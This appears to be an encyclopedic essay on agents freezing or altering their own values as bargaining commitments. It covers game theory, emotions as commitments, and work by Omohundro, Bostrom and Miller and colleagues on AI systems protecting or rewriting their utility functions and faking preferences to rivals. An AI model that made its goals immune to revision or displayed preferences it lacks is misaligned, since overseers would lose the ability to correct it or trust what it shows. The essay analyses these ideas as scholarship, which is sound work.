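# Freezing one's own values as a bargaining commitment

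## Commitment, credibility and what it means to freeze a value

An agent freezes a value when it makes one of its own preferences impossible to revise, whether through reflection, new evidence or pressure. A person, a government or an AI system might do this when bargaining, expecting a rival to notice, conclude that pressure is useless and offer better terms. This is an extreme case of a tactic that the economist Thomas Schelling described in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom to choose. Bargainers usually do this by outward means, such as a contract or a public pledge, whereas an agent that freezes a value gives up the ability to change what it wants.

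The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If a shopper and a stallholder haggle over a lamp and fail to agree, she goes home without it and he keeps it. This is their *disagreement outcome*, what each side gets if they reach no bargain, and neither has reason to accept a deal that is worse for them.

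A *threat* is an announcement that one will do something the other party dislikes unless it complies. For example, a parent on the motorway threatens to turn the car round if two quarrelling children say another word. Schelling was mainly interested in threats like this one, which the threatener would rather not carry out. By contrast, a shop that warns thieves it will call the police is only reporting what it would do anyway. A *promise* is an announcement that one will do something the other party wants if it complies. For example, a householder asks a builder to start on Monday and promises to pay when the roof is done, but once it is done she has a reason to cheat.

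A threat or promise is *credible* when the other party expects the speaker to carry it out if the occasion arises. A parent's threat of "no pudding tonight" is credible because the parent can easily carry it out, while a threat to turn back after two hours of driving is not. Some writers define credibility by the speaker's interest instead. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), a paper on machines with general intelligence (AGI), calls a threat non-credible if it will not be in the agent's interest to carry it out. The two definitions agree as long as the rival knows what the agent wants, but they can differ when it doesn't. For example, if an agent wants revenge but cannot prove that it does, carrying out its threat is in its interest, yet the threat deters nobody. Bargaining tactics work by influencing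 what the rival believes, so expectation is the more useful test.

A *commitment* is a step by which an agent removes or penalises its own later options to change what another party does. The shopper might leave her cards at home, bring a single $20 note and empty her purse in front of the stallholder, so that he can see she is unable to pay $30. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff explain in their Econlib introduction to game theory that losing freedom in this way can help because it removes the temptation to break one's promise or to forgive what one had threatened to punish.

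### Two small games

In the ultimatum game, two players have $100 to divide in a single round. The proposer names a split. The responder either accepts it, and each player takes their share, or refuses it, and both get nothing.

For games in which players take turns, Dixit and Nalebuff recommend looking ahead and reasoning back. The responder moves last. If she cares only about her own money, she will accept any positive sum. The proposer foresees this and, if he also cares only about his own money, offers her $1 and keeps $99. Even if she told him beforehand that she would refuse anything under $40, he has no reason to believe her, since refusing the $1 would cost her $1 and gain her nothing.

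In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each decides whether to swerve without knowing what the other has decided. The table below gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither driver could do better by changing only his own choice. In both, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but the rules don't determine who does which. That depends on what each driver believes the other will do. Suppose A thinks there is a chance *p* that B will go straight. Swerving then gives A −*p* on average, while going straight gives (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. Going straight is better only if *p* is below 10%. With these payoffs, B can therefore make A swerve by convincing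 him that the chance is above 10%, without making him certain.

The standard example of how to produce such a belief, which the online chapter *Strategic moves and commitment* repeats, is a driver who removes his steering wheel. This works unless the other driver has just done the same.

### Changing a preference, fixing it and showing it

Now suppose the responder in the ultimatum game can alter her own tastes. She makes herself loathe low offers so much that taking $39 would feel worse to her than getting nothing. So far, this is only a change of preference. Economists would describe it as a change in her utility function, the rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much she wants it. Her *original values*, what she cared about before the change, concerned only money, and she judges by them whether the change benefits her. If the proposer reacts by offering $40, it does,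 because $40 is much better than $1 by her original values.

Acquiring the new taste is a separate step from making it unalterable. She might acquire the loathing and still be able to lose it later. She has a *frozen value* only when she can no longer revise it. A person can also freeze a preference without changing it. For example, a man who has always despised stingy offers could make himself unable to stop despising them.

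The proposer learns nothing from any of this. An agent's *observability* is how well rivals can see its preferences, and a frozen value harms its holder when observability is low. The proposer, unaware of the change, offers $1. She refuses it and, by her original values, has lost a dollar. Ideally, she would display a loathing she does not have. Miller and colleagues make this point about machines and add that other agents ought to recognize the incentive to fake and look for evidence that is hard to counterfeit.

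An agent with a frozen value need not be a stubborn bargainer, and missing this probably does more damage than the previous confusion. The standard imaginary example in this field is a machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist. If that goal is frozen for ever, the machine will still give in to a blackmailer whenever doing so leaves more paperclips than refusing would. Its conduct is exactly as open to pressure as before. To become a poor target, it would have to adopt a preference about its own conduct under pressure, such as an enormous aversion to giving in. The machine in the short story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper adopts such a preference.

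Freezing an ordinary goal can still help in a bargain, but only where the rival was hoping to change the goal itself. If two states dispute a province, and the people of one may well care less about it in thirty years, the other state has a reason to wait. If those people can never care less, waiting gains the other state nothing, at least in that way.

### Strategic freezing and freezing from conviction

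*Strategic freezing* means freezing a value because of the effect this will have on rivals, while *freezing from conviction* means doing so because one believes the value is right and fears losing it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, describes a religious zealot who, given the technology, would make his certainty immune to all evidence. This is freezing from conviction, because he would have the same motive without any rivals.

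The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gives a more general reason for holding on to one's goals. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later. He calls this goal-content integrity. Unlike conviction, it doesn't require believing that the goal is right, but like conviction, it would apply even to an agent with no rivals. Strategy can also be a reason to change goals. Bostrom thinks an agent might deliberately change its final goals in some cases, such as when others can see those goals and would not otherwise trust it with a beneficial deal. Unlike a believer, who wants to keep the value they have, a strategist wants whichever value gets the best terms, even if that means acquiring a new one.

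To tell the motives apart, we can ask whether the agent would still freeze the value if no rival could ever find out. The zealot would, but the strategist would not. The strategist would also much prefer a perfect fake, since it would leave her free to change her mind later, while the zealot has no use for one. Real agents will often have both motives, and some have neither. Forethought also imagines a political extremist who fixes his preference for his party to prove his loyalty to his own side.

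The motive for freezing affects which values get frozen. Someone who freezes a value out of conviction is at least sure of it at the time. Someone who freezes one as a bargaining strategy may have serious doubts about it and freeze it anyway, because a rival would try to exploit those doubts.

### Where the idea came from

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he came to the idea of commitment as a graduate student. His 1956 essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Credible Threats* (2025) remarks that formal work in his tradition tended to take the power to commit for granted. Two economists looked for that power in emotions, treating feelings such as anger and guilt as commitments: Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility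 Function* (1987) and a 1988 book. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed in 2008). He expected AI systems to protect their utility functions from almost any change, with an exception for a system that adds a preference for revenge and lets its opponent see it. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he credited that exception to Carl Shulman. A 2020 paper by Miller and colleagues extended it to promises, negotiation and blackmail.

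### Four conditions

According to Miller and colleagues, a machine would want to alter its utility function when it expects the change to serve its old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe what it wants. An agent so powerful that nobody else's behaviour matters to it would therefore have no strategic reason to change its values. Whether the commitment device works once an agent tries it is a slightly different question, which depends on four conditions. The responder who has come to loathe offers under $40 can illustrate all four.

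1. The frozen value changes what the agent would do. The responder must really be ready to refuse $39 when it is on the table. Suppose she has only a mild distaste for offers under $40, one that $5 would make up for. She would then turn down $1 but accept $6, and a proposer who knows this will offer her $6. That is still more than the dollar she would have got before. The size of the gain depends on how much the new preference alters her conduct, and a value that leaves her conduct under pressure as it was gains her nothing.

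2. The rival sees it. Certainty is again more than she needs. An offer of $40 leaves the proposer with $60 for sure. An offer of $1 leaves him with $99 if her loathing is a pretence and with nothing if it is real. If he cares about his average takings, he should offer $40 once he thinks the chance that it is real exceeds about 39%. In Chicken the corresponding figure was 10%, because a crash is so much worse, relative to what a driver stands to win, than the loss of a share of $100. The worse the disagreement outcome is for the rival, the less proof the rival needs before giving way.

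3. It cannot be undone, or at any rate not until the rival has acted. If the proposer thinks that she can talk herself out of the loathing, he will offer $1 and leave her to it. A new preference does protect itself to some extent, since a person who sincerely loathes mean offers has no wish to stop. But her old fondness for money may survive alongside it and win in the end. A machine might also have hidden some mechanism that later restores its earlier goals, a possibility that Miller and colleagues expect other machines to worry about.

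4. It comes before the rival has bound itself. In the ultimatum game the proposer cannot improve his offer once he has made it. A responder who acquires her loathing after he has offered $10 can only refuse, and lose the $10. Schelling gave the same advice to anyone who hopes to deter a threat by being too obstinate to heed it: the obstinacy has to be on show before the other side commits itself. A driver who pulls out his steering wheel second, after his opponent's has already gone out of the window, has only made sure of the crash.

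## How a changed preference shifts the terms of a bargain

The ultimatum game has a definite answer because its rules fix who makes the offer and allow only one. Most haggling has no such rules. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its owner would sell for $16,000 or more. Any price between those figures is better for both of them than no sale. If they are about to agree on $18,000, she knows that he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house, and he knows that she would take $17,000 rather than lose the buyer. At any price in the range, at least one of them would have settled for worse, and the other knows it. Schelling opened his 1956 essay with this problem and concluded that the range has "no resting place".

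Better information would not help, since these two already know each other's limits. Each will concede only if convinced that the other won't, and that depends on guesses about the other's guesses. Usher (2008) argues in *Mysterious Bargaining* that fifty years of later theory made no progress on this difficulty. Models that single out one bargain mostly rely on a shared sense of fairness or a fixed procedure, such as the ultimatum game, and he thinks both are too far from real negotiation to predict its terms. Schelling looked for the answer in the tactics people use, above all commitment.

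### A bet on the price of a house

The buyer wants the owner to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. This is false, and a truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood, so Schelling advises making it true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain nothing, because he would be paying $16,000 for something worth $16,000 to him.

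A bet works better. The buyer signs an enforceable agreement to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $16,000 he gains $4,000. At $16,001 he would owe the forfeit and end up $1,001 worse off than if he had walked away. He will therefore refuse any price above $16,000, and he can show the owner the contract as proof. The forfeit must be at least $4,000, his gain at $16,000. With a $3,000 forfeit, he would still pay up to $17,000.

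Schelling never gives the owner's lowest price, but $16,000 fits his conclusion that the buyer gets the best point in the range. If she would have taken $14,000, the bet only shortens the range, and they can still haggle between $14,000 and $16,000. If she needed $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that would have benefited them both. She might also be so angry that she keeps the house out of spite.

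The bet is also weak because the owner can pay the third party to cancel it. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he has reason to accept $100 if the owner threatens to sell at that price otherwise. Once he accepts, the buyer is no longer committed. The forfeit is only a payment to the third party, so he can waive it. Betting with many people would make this harder, because the owner would have to find and pay them all.

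Real negotiators use devices that are less artificial. Schelling describes union officials who intend to demand $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the firm can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. They can then truthfully tell management that they would lose their positions if they gave way.

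### The same bet, made with a taste

A change of preference can serve the same purpose as the forfeit, without anyone to hold the money. Suppose the house buyer could stop caring how far he walks to work. The house would then be worth $16,000 to him, just as if he had moved the business, but the walk would still be short. If he originally wanted the short walk itself, rather than the pleasure he took in it, then by his original values he gets a $20,000 house for $16,000.

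Miller and colleagues give a simpler case, in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. Suppose both agents care only about money at first. One then gives herself a horror of agreeing to less than $80, and feeling that horror would be as bad for her as losing $1,000. The table shows what each deal is worth to her before and after the change. Failing to agree is worth 0 to her in both cases.

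| Her share | Worth to her by original values | Worth to her by changed values | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 | −950 | $50 |
| $79 | 79 | −921 | $21 |
| $80 | 80 | 80 | $20 |

Before the change, she prefers any of these deals to nothing, so he can hope to give her $50 or less. After it, she would rather have nothing than $79. If he knows this, he must choose between keeping $20 and getting nothing, so he gives her $80. By her original values, she is $30 better off than with an even split. The horror could be much weaker than $1,000, since anything above $79 would make her refuse any deal that gives her less than $80.

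To make the agent a hard bargainer, the horror has to come from agreeing to a bad deal, not from ending up with too little. In Miller and colleagues' wording, she suffers if she does not *get* at least 80 per cent. Taken literally, this means she would also suffer the loss of 1,000 when the talks failed. Failed talks would then be worth −1,000 to her and a deal at $50 would be worth −950, so she would take the $50.

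She also needs to be fairly confident that he will give way. When the alternative is an even split, demanding $80 pays only if he is more than 62.5% likely to agree, because 62.5% of $80 is $50. If he has given himself the same horror, both get nothing.

Unlike with the house buyer's bet, no one receives what she loses, so he cannot pay anyone to waive it. But he has to believe in her loss, and a horror that stops at exactly $80 is odd. Schelling observed that commitments usually need a rationale. A union can hardly hold firm on a wage of just over $2.07 when $2.02 is so close, but it can hold firm on profit sharing or cost-of-living increases. The same is probably true of tastes. A rival will more readily believe that someone hates being cheated, or that a people is attached to its holy places, than that someone cares intensely about a particular number.

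### Threats and the taste for revenge

The taste for revenge is one of three exceptions that Omohundro allows to his rule that AI systems will protect their utility functions. All three arise because the utility function is physically stored. A system's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for the time its stored function has the value zero. A system might also delete parts of the function that take up a lot of storage and that it never expects to need. Adding a taste for revenge makes sense only because an opponent can inspect what the system has stored.

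A numerical example shows how strong the taste for retaliation has to be. Suppose a raider can take goods worth 30 from an agent, and retaliating would cost the agent another 10 and the raider 50. By its original values, the agent loses 30 if it does nothing and 40 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. The raider foresees this and attacks.

Now the agent adds a taste for revenge worth 15. By its changed values, retaliating counts as −25 and not retaliating as −30, so it would hit back. Any taste worth more than 10, the amount the agent loses by hitting back, would have this effect. A raider who sees this expects to gain 30 and lose 50, and so does not attack. By its original values, the agent has avoided a loss of 30, and it never has to retaliate. If the raider attacks anyway, the agent loses 40 instead of 30 by those same values. Where a raid would otherwise have been certain, the change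 therefore leaves the agent better off on average if it deters the raider more than one time in four.

Revenge is suited to deterrence because it is conditional. In one of the small games at the end of his essay, Schelling points out that a deterrent requires committing to a rule (if you do this, I will do that), not just to a single action. If the agent merely enjoyed hurting the raider, it would attack him whatever he did, and he would have no reason to hold back.

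Schelling also noticed that a threatener could pretend to have a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself. He thought this option was "most readily available to the truly revengeful". He similarly remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

### Promises, and the cost of being unable to lie

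Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises him a large reward if he drives him home. The man cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. Once home, he would have no reason to pay. He knows this, so the stranger can tell that the promise is a lie and leaves him in the desert for the night.

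Suppose the lift is worth $1,000 to the man, the reward is $200 and the stranger's trouble amounts to $50. If breaking his word hurt the man as much as losing $300, he would pay on arrival. The stranger would accept and gain $150, and the man would be $800 better off by his original, purely selfish values.

An agent whose threat works never has to carry it out, but this man has to hand over $200 every time his promise works. By his original values, he would ideally have the scruple until the stranger starts the engine and lose it on the doorstep, so the stranger has good reason to ask how long it will last.

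Miller and colleagues recommend the same remedy for a machine that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. The machine can change its preferences so that breaking its word would be a large loss to it. If it deals with people repeatedly, its reputation may already be enough to keep it honest. But a machine that can rewrite its preferences has less to lose by cheating, because even after cheating in public it can win back trust by altering itself, so others will rely less on its reputation. Once people know that it could make itself honest, they will also be suspicious if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that visibly forces the speaker to tell the truth. If anyone could cast it on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial, those who didn't would look like liars.

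Miller and colleagues use the example of a castle to show why it can be a mistake for an agent to make itself incapable of lying. The castle is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and only its defender will know which. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong and destroy it if he knows it is weak. If he can't tell, he will raid the surrounding fields, which does a little damage.

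If the attacker knows the defender can lie, the defender cannot tell him anything useful, so he always raids the fields. If the attacker knows the defender cannot lie, the defender will announce the castle's strength whenever it is strong. The attacker therefore infers from silence that the castle is weak, and destroys it. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the crops are lost, the honest defender loses 50 on average and the potential liar loses 10. Honesty is worse whenever a raid does less than half as much damage as the loss of the castle.

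The honest defender can no longer keep a secret, because declining to answer gives him away, an effect economists call unraveling. A preference for keeping promises, with no objection to other lies, may not prevent this. The owner of a strong castle could promise that he was telling the truth, and an owner who declined to promise would then reveal that his castle was weak. An agent that wants to be believed in some bargains and keep its secrets in others needs a preference that depends on which kind of bargain it is in.

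### Resisting blackmail

For blackmail to work, the victim must believe both that the blackmailer will harm her if she refuses and that he won't if she pays. Suppose he demands 20 and threatens to do her 100 worth of damage, which would cost him 5. By her original values, she pays if she believes him. Now suppose she makes herself loathe submission so much that giving in feels as bad as losing 200. Paying would then be as bad for her as losing 220, while refusing would be as bad as losing 100, so she refuses. Any loathing equivalent to a loss of more than 80 would have the same effect. A blackmailer who sees this gains nothing by threatening her, and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If he leaves her alone, she is 20 better off by her original values than if she had paid.

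If he does the damage anyway, she loses 100 instead of 20. If he would certainly have extorted the money otherwise, her loathing leaves her better off on average only if the chance that he does the damage anyway is below 20%. She needs much better odds than the agent with a taste for revenge, because refusing to pay a determined blackmailer loses her much more than hitting back at a raider loses that agent.

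Miller and colleagues point out that it is also hard to define what the agent should loathe. Someone who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who asks for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Too broad an aversion would prevent the agent from buying coffee or paying some of its enemies to change sides, while too narrow an aversion would let clever blackmailers get around it by rephrasing their demands. Schelling noticed much the same problem with threats, which are less credible when the other party can see a loophole. Freezing the preference makes the problem worse, because the agent cannot correct the definition later.

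A machine that weighs every possibility by its probability is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine gives him something small. Even if the machine puts the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion, the threatened loss may be large enough to make giving in look worthwhile. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could give itself a desire for revenge on such people, or stop caring about the very unlikely disasters they invoke. But if it stopped caring about unlikely disasters, it could suffer a large loss when a real one came along.

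### Why resolving to do it is not enough

These agents need new preferences because they cannot simply decide to keep a promise, even when deciding would help them. Parfit's stranded driver would get home if he could decide to keep his promise to pay, but he says, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." He knows that he never acts against his own interest and that paying will be against his interest once he is home. As long as he knows both, he cannot intend to pay, even if he says he will.

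In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that isolates the difficulty, which Somers (2010) quotes at length in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

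Most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, so there is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how anyone could sincerely intend to drink. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that the model's solution is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

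A person who would hate to leave the vial undrunk has no trouble intending to drink it, because she will want to. A taste for revenge similarly gives the raider's victim a reason to retaliate that remains after the attack, when it is too late to deter it.

Real intentions are less clear than the puzzle assumes. Schelling imagines a buyer who has firmly resolved not to go above his figure because he is certain that the seller will give in. If the seller does, even the buyer may never have known what he would have done otherwise. This kind of resolve sometimes works, but it works less well against a rival who can tell that it depends on certainty, because the rival can remove that certainty by holding out for a while.

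Parfit's best-known example uses temporary irrationality rather than an intention or a new preference. A robber breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold, or he will start killing the owner's children. The police are at least fifteen minutes away, and even if the owner obeys, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The owner takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He then tells the robber, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." *Rational Irrationality* (2005), a blog post, quotes this passage from the book. Threats no longer affect what the owner does, so the robber may as well leave.

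In Parfit's case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a homeowner takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber can't force him to open his safe. The drug breaks the link between what the owner wants and what he does, without making him want anything new, so threats no longer work on him. It also wears off, which is an advantage over freezing a value, because he needs protection only until the robber leaves.

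### Whether it is rational to follow through

Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but that what the owner did under its influence was not. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) reports Gauthier's view that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when we know the act will be harmful. Gauthier was mainly concerned with promises. He thought that others would be unwilling to make agreements with people who would cheat whenever it benefited them, and that we are too bad at hiding our intentions to get away with pretending to be trustworthy. He argued that it is therefore in our interest to be trustworthy, and so it is rational to keep an inconvenient promise.

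If it is rational to act on any disposition that we benefit from having, Kavka's toxin puzzle is easy to solve. We benefit from being someone who drinks the toxin after intending to, so drinking it would be rational, and we could form the intention. Gauthier made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence. An intention to retaliate might prevent an attack, but he thought we could not form it if we believed retaliation to be irrational.

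Parfit's main counterexample has two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. To stay free, the other acquires a disposition to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's early view implies, as he at one time accepted, that it is rational for the threatened man to refuse the coconut and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition.

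Gauthier later retreated to the claim that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. Parfit replied by supposing that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. The disposition would then have done him more good than harm overall, and on this view he would still have to die for the coconut, even if a rescue party had just landed. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting, but then he could no longer defend keeping a promise when one could break it quickly and in secret, since at that moment being trustworthy is a drawback. Nor could he defend carrying out a threat that has already failed to deter, unless there are still other people to impress.

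Parfit reports another objection, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier originally began from the ordinary theory of self-interest, on which we should do what is best for ourselves, and pointed out that we would be better off believing his theory instead. But the two theories contradict each other, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, the fact that we should believe Gauthier's by its standard is no evidence that Gauthier's is true. A belief can be useful without being true, and it is also hard to acquire a belief just because it would be useful.

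These objections seem decisive about what is rational, at least for threats. Parfit grants that Gauthier's view has some appeal for promises. Whether retaliation is rational matters less for bargaining, because the raider stays at home if he expects retaliation, rational or not. And an agent that has truly acquired a taste for revenge need not be irrational in the way the drugged man is. When it retaliates, it is doing what it now most wants, even though the act is a mistake by its original values.

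### How the original values can gain

It still seems paradoxical that an agent could do better by its original values once it has stopped acting on them. If the new conduct is better by the old values, why not adopt the conduct and keep the values? Miller and colleagues raise this objection to their own first condition, that the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change. They answer that the best conduct sometimes includes changing one's values. They imagine a villain with a scanner that can read utility functions, who will shoot you and destroy everything you care about unless you adopt the utility function he names. Imitating the conduct that goes with it would not satisfy him.

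The same reasoning applies, less dramatically, when a rival reacts to what he sees. Let U(*a*, *r*) be the value, by the agent's original values, of response *a* to the rival's action *r*. For any given *r*, acting on the original values is at least as good as acting on others. If he has already offered $79, accepting gives her $79 and refusing gives her nothing. But this comparison holds *r* fixed, and he chooses *r* based on how he expects her to respond. He may well offer $50 to a woman who would accept $79, while one who would refuse $79 gets $80. Being someone who would refuse therefore gets her a better offer, even though refusing an offer he has already made only loses her money.

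In most of the cases above, a successful change doesn't make the agent do anything its original values would condemn. The woman takes $80, which she would have liked to do before the change too. The raider and the blackmailer stay away. The stranded driver is the exception because he has to pay the reward, but he still gains more than he pays.

Miller and colleagues give one example in which a machine's original and new values permanently conflict. A machine that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies who will try to harm it, so it visibly gives itself an intense hatred of green paperclips. Its enemies then make as many green paperclips as they can, which torments the machine but also produces the paperclips it originally wanted.

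None of this protects the original values from a second change. In another of Miller and colleagues' stories, a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants thumbtacks form an alliance. Each adopts a half-and-half mixture of the two goals because it expects to gain by its original values. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because, by their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first machine now detests paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, even though it consented to both changes for good reasons by the values it had at the time.

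To prevent this, the machine could have included in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original values. But that would have made it a less attractive ally, because the thumbtack machine wants a partner whose new fondness for thumbtacks will last. It has reason to distrust one that still judges further changes by its old preference for paperclips.

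## Emotions as commitments that nobody chose

Nobody can yet rewrite their own preferences, but ordinary people already have tastes much like the ones described above. Many feel terrible about breaking a promise even when nobody would find out, and many will hit back at someone who has wronged them even when walking away would leave them better off. They did not choose these feelings in order to bargain better, but Hirshleifer and Frank each asked whether the feelings might still benefit them by changing how others treat them.

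Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* argues that emotions can guarantee both. Anger can guarantee a threat because, when the time comes to carry it out, an angry person wants to retaliate more than he wants to save his money. Affection can guarantee a promise because someone who is fond of you will still want to give you what she promised after you have done your part.

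### When anger pays and when affection does

The simplest setting for this idea is a two-stage game, in which one player acts, the other responds, and the game ends. A well-known example is economist Gary Becker's 1974 "Rotten Kid" model, in which a selfish person deals with someone who cares about him. The version here uses made-up numbers.

A mother owns a shop where her son works. He cares only about his own money. If he works hard, she earns 100 and he earns 20. If he slacks, she earns 50 and he earns 40, because he spends half the week on paid jobs for his friends. She then decides whether to do anything about it.

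If she also cares only about money, she does nothing. She would like to promise him 30 for working hard, which would leave both better off than if he slacked. But he knows she would keep the 30 once he had done the work, so he slacks.

Now suppose she is fond of him and likes him to have at least 40% of whatever the two of them earn. He will then choose to work hard. If he does, they earn 120 together and she gives him 28, which brings him up to 48. If he slacks, they earn 90, and she gives him nothing because he already has more than 40% of that.

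Suppose instead that she has a temper. If he slacks, she will throw him out of the flat above the shop, which costs her 10 in rent and him 25. Slacking would leave him with 15, so he works hard again.

| The mother | Son's income if he works hard | Son's income if he slacks | What he does | Her income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 20 | 40 | Slacks | 50 |
| Fond of him | 48 | 40 | Works hard | 72 |
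| Hot-tempered | 20 | 15 | Works hard | 100 |

Her fondness makes her richer only within limits. If she wanted him to have less than a third of the total, her gift would be too small to make hard work worth his while. If she wanted him to have more than about 58%, she would give away more than his hard work brought her. Her temper deters him from slacking only if he expects to lose more than the 20 he would gain.

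The mother's temper leaves the son with 20 when he could have had 40, though it looks like the better option for her because she never has to act on it. If he could earn 30 elsewhere, he would leave the hot-tempered mother but stay with the fond one. Anger is therefore most useful against people who can't avoid you, such as a neighbour or an invader, while affection is more useful when you need a willing partner.

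Both feelings work only because the mother acts last. If she handed over the 28 at the start of the week, her son would take it, slack and end up with 68. Hirshleifer had already stressed the importance of having the last word in a 1977 article that contrasted Shakespeare with Becker. King Lear gives up the last word when he hands his kingdom to his daughters and then relies on their gratitude.

Fondness is also usually a lasting attitude to a person, while anger is a reaction to something he has done. The title of Hirshleifer's later article, *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), draws a similar contrast. The mother's gift depends only on how much money her son has, and she doesn't ask why he worked hard. Netzer and Schmutzler show in *Rotten kids with bad intentions* that if goodwill depends on the other person's intentions, a selfish player and one with social preferences treat each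 other unkindly in every equilibrium. This is presumably because a son who works only for the reward has shown no kindness for his mother to repay. In many two-stage games, including ones about employment and gifts, the result is also wasteful, because another outcome would have made one player richer without making the other poorer. So affection can guarantee a promise to a selfish person, but perhaps only if his selfishness does little to reduce it.

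### Natural selection as the one who chooses

Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, proposed that natural selection, rather than strategic choice, gave people love, sympathy, jealousy and rage because these feelings worked as commitments. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe this as a theory of the emotions that Schelling had invented by accident.

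In their view, an emotion is a procedure that evolved for a purpose that the person feeling it may not know. People felt disgust at rotten meat long before anyone knew about microbes, and they still feel it towards a dead cockroach that they know is sterile. A man who wants to board a plane may be too frightened of heights to do it. This matters for bargaining because anger that stopped as soon as a person saw that retaliation was pointless would be no better a commitment than a resolution.

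However, Reed and DeScioli also argue that emotions depend on the balance of harms and benefits. A starving hunter is less afraid of a poisonous snake, and a thirsty traveller is less disgusted by dirty water. If anger were this sensitive to harm, a raider could calm his victim by making retaliation more dangerous. To guarantee a threat, anger has to be insensitive to at least some of the danger when the time comes to act. Natural selection could still have adjusted for that danger beforehand, by making people about as hot-tempered as was advantageous to their ancestors. Since most people don't attack a man with a gun however angry they are, anger is probably only a partial commitment.

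### Why honest and dishonest people coexist

Frank's 1987 article on trust begins with a blush, which is embarrassing when it reveals a lie but very useful to someone who needs others to trust him. Parfit's stranded driver also blushed, and he was left in the desert because the blush showed that he was going to cheat. Blushing helps people who also have a conscience.

Frank argues that the advantage of having a conscience depends on how many other people have one, which would explain why some people lack one even though it is useful. The following model illustrates this with simple numbers similar to his.

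People pair up as partners. Two honest partners earn 40 each. A cheat who is paired with an honest partner earns 60 and leaves the partner with nothing, and two cheats earn 20 each. An honest person can pay 10 to examine people's characters closely enough to be sure of finding an honest partner. Over time, whichever type earns more becomes more common.

An honest person who pays for this inspection earns 40 − 10 = 30. One who takes the first partner available earns 40*h* on average, where *h* is the share of the population that is honest, so inspection is worthwhile only while *h* is below 75%.

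- Below 75%, honest people inspect and find each other. They earn 30, while the cheats are left with other cheats and earn 20. Honesty spreads.
- Above 75%, honest people stop bothering. They earn 40*h*, while a cheat earns 60*h* + 20(1 − *h*), which is always 20 more. Cheating spreads.

The population settles at about three-quarters honest. If inspection cost only 4, the population would settle at 90% honest, because honest people would go on checking until cheats were rarer. If inspection cost more than 20, honest people would earn less than cheats even when they found each other, and they would die out.

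Honest people become careless, which lets cheats survive. Once there are too many cheats, carelessness is no longer worthwhile, and this lets honest people survive. A conscience therefore doesn't have to be an advantage to everyone. In this model, it is valuable to its owner only while enough others are looking for it.

### What faces do to offers

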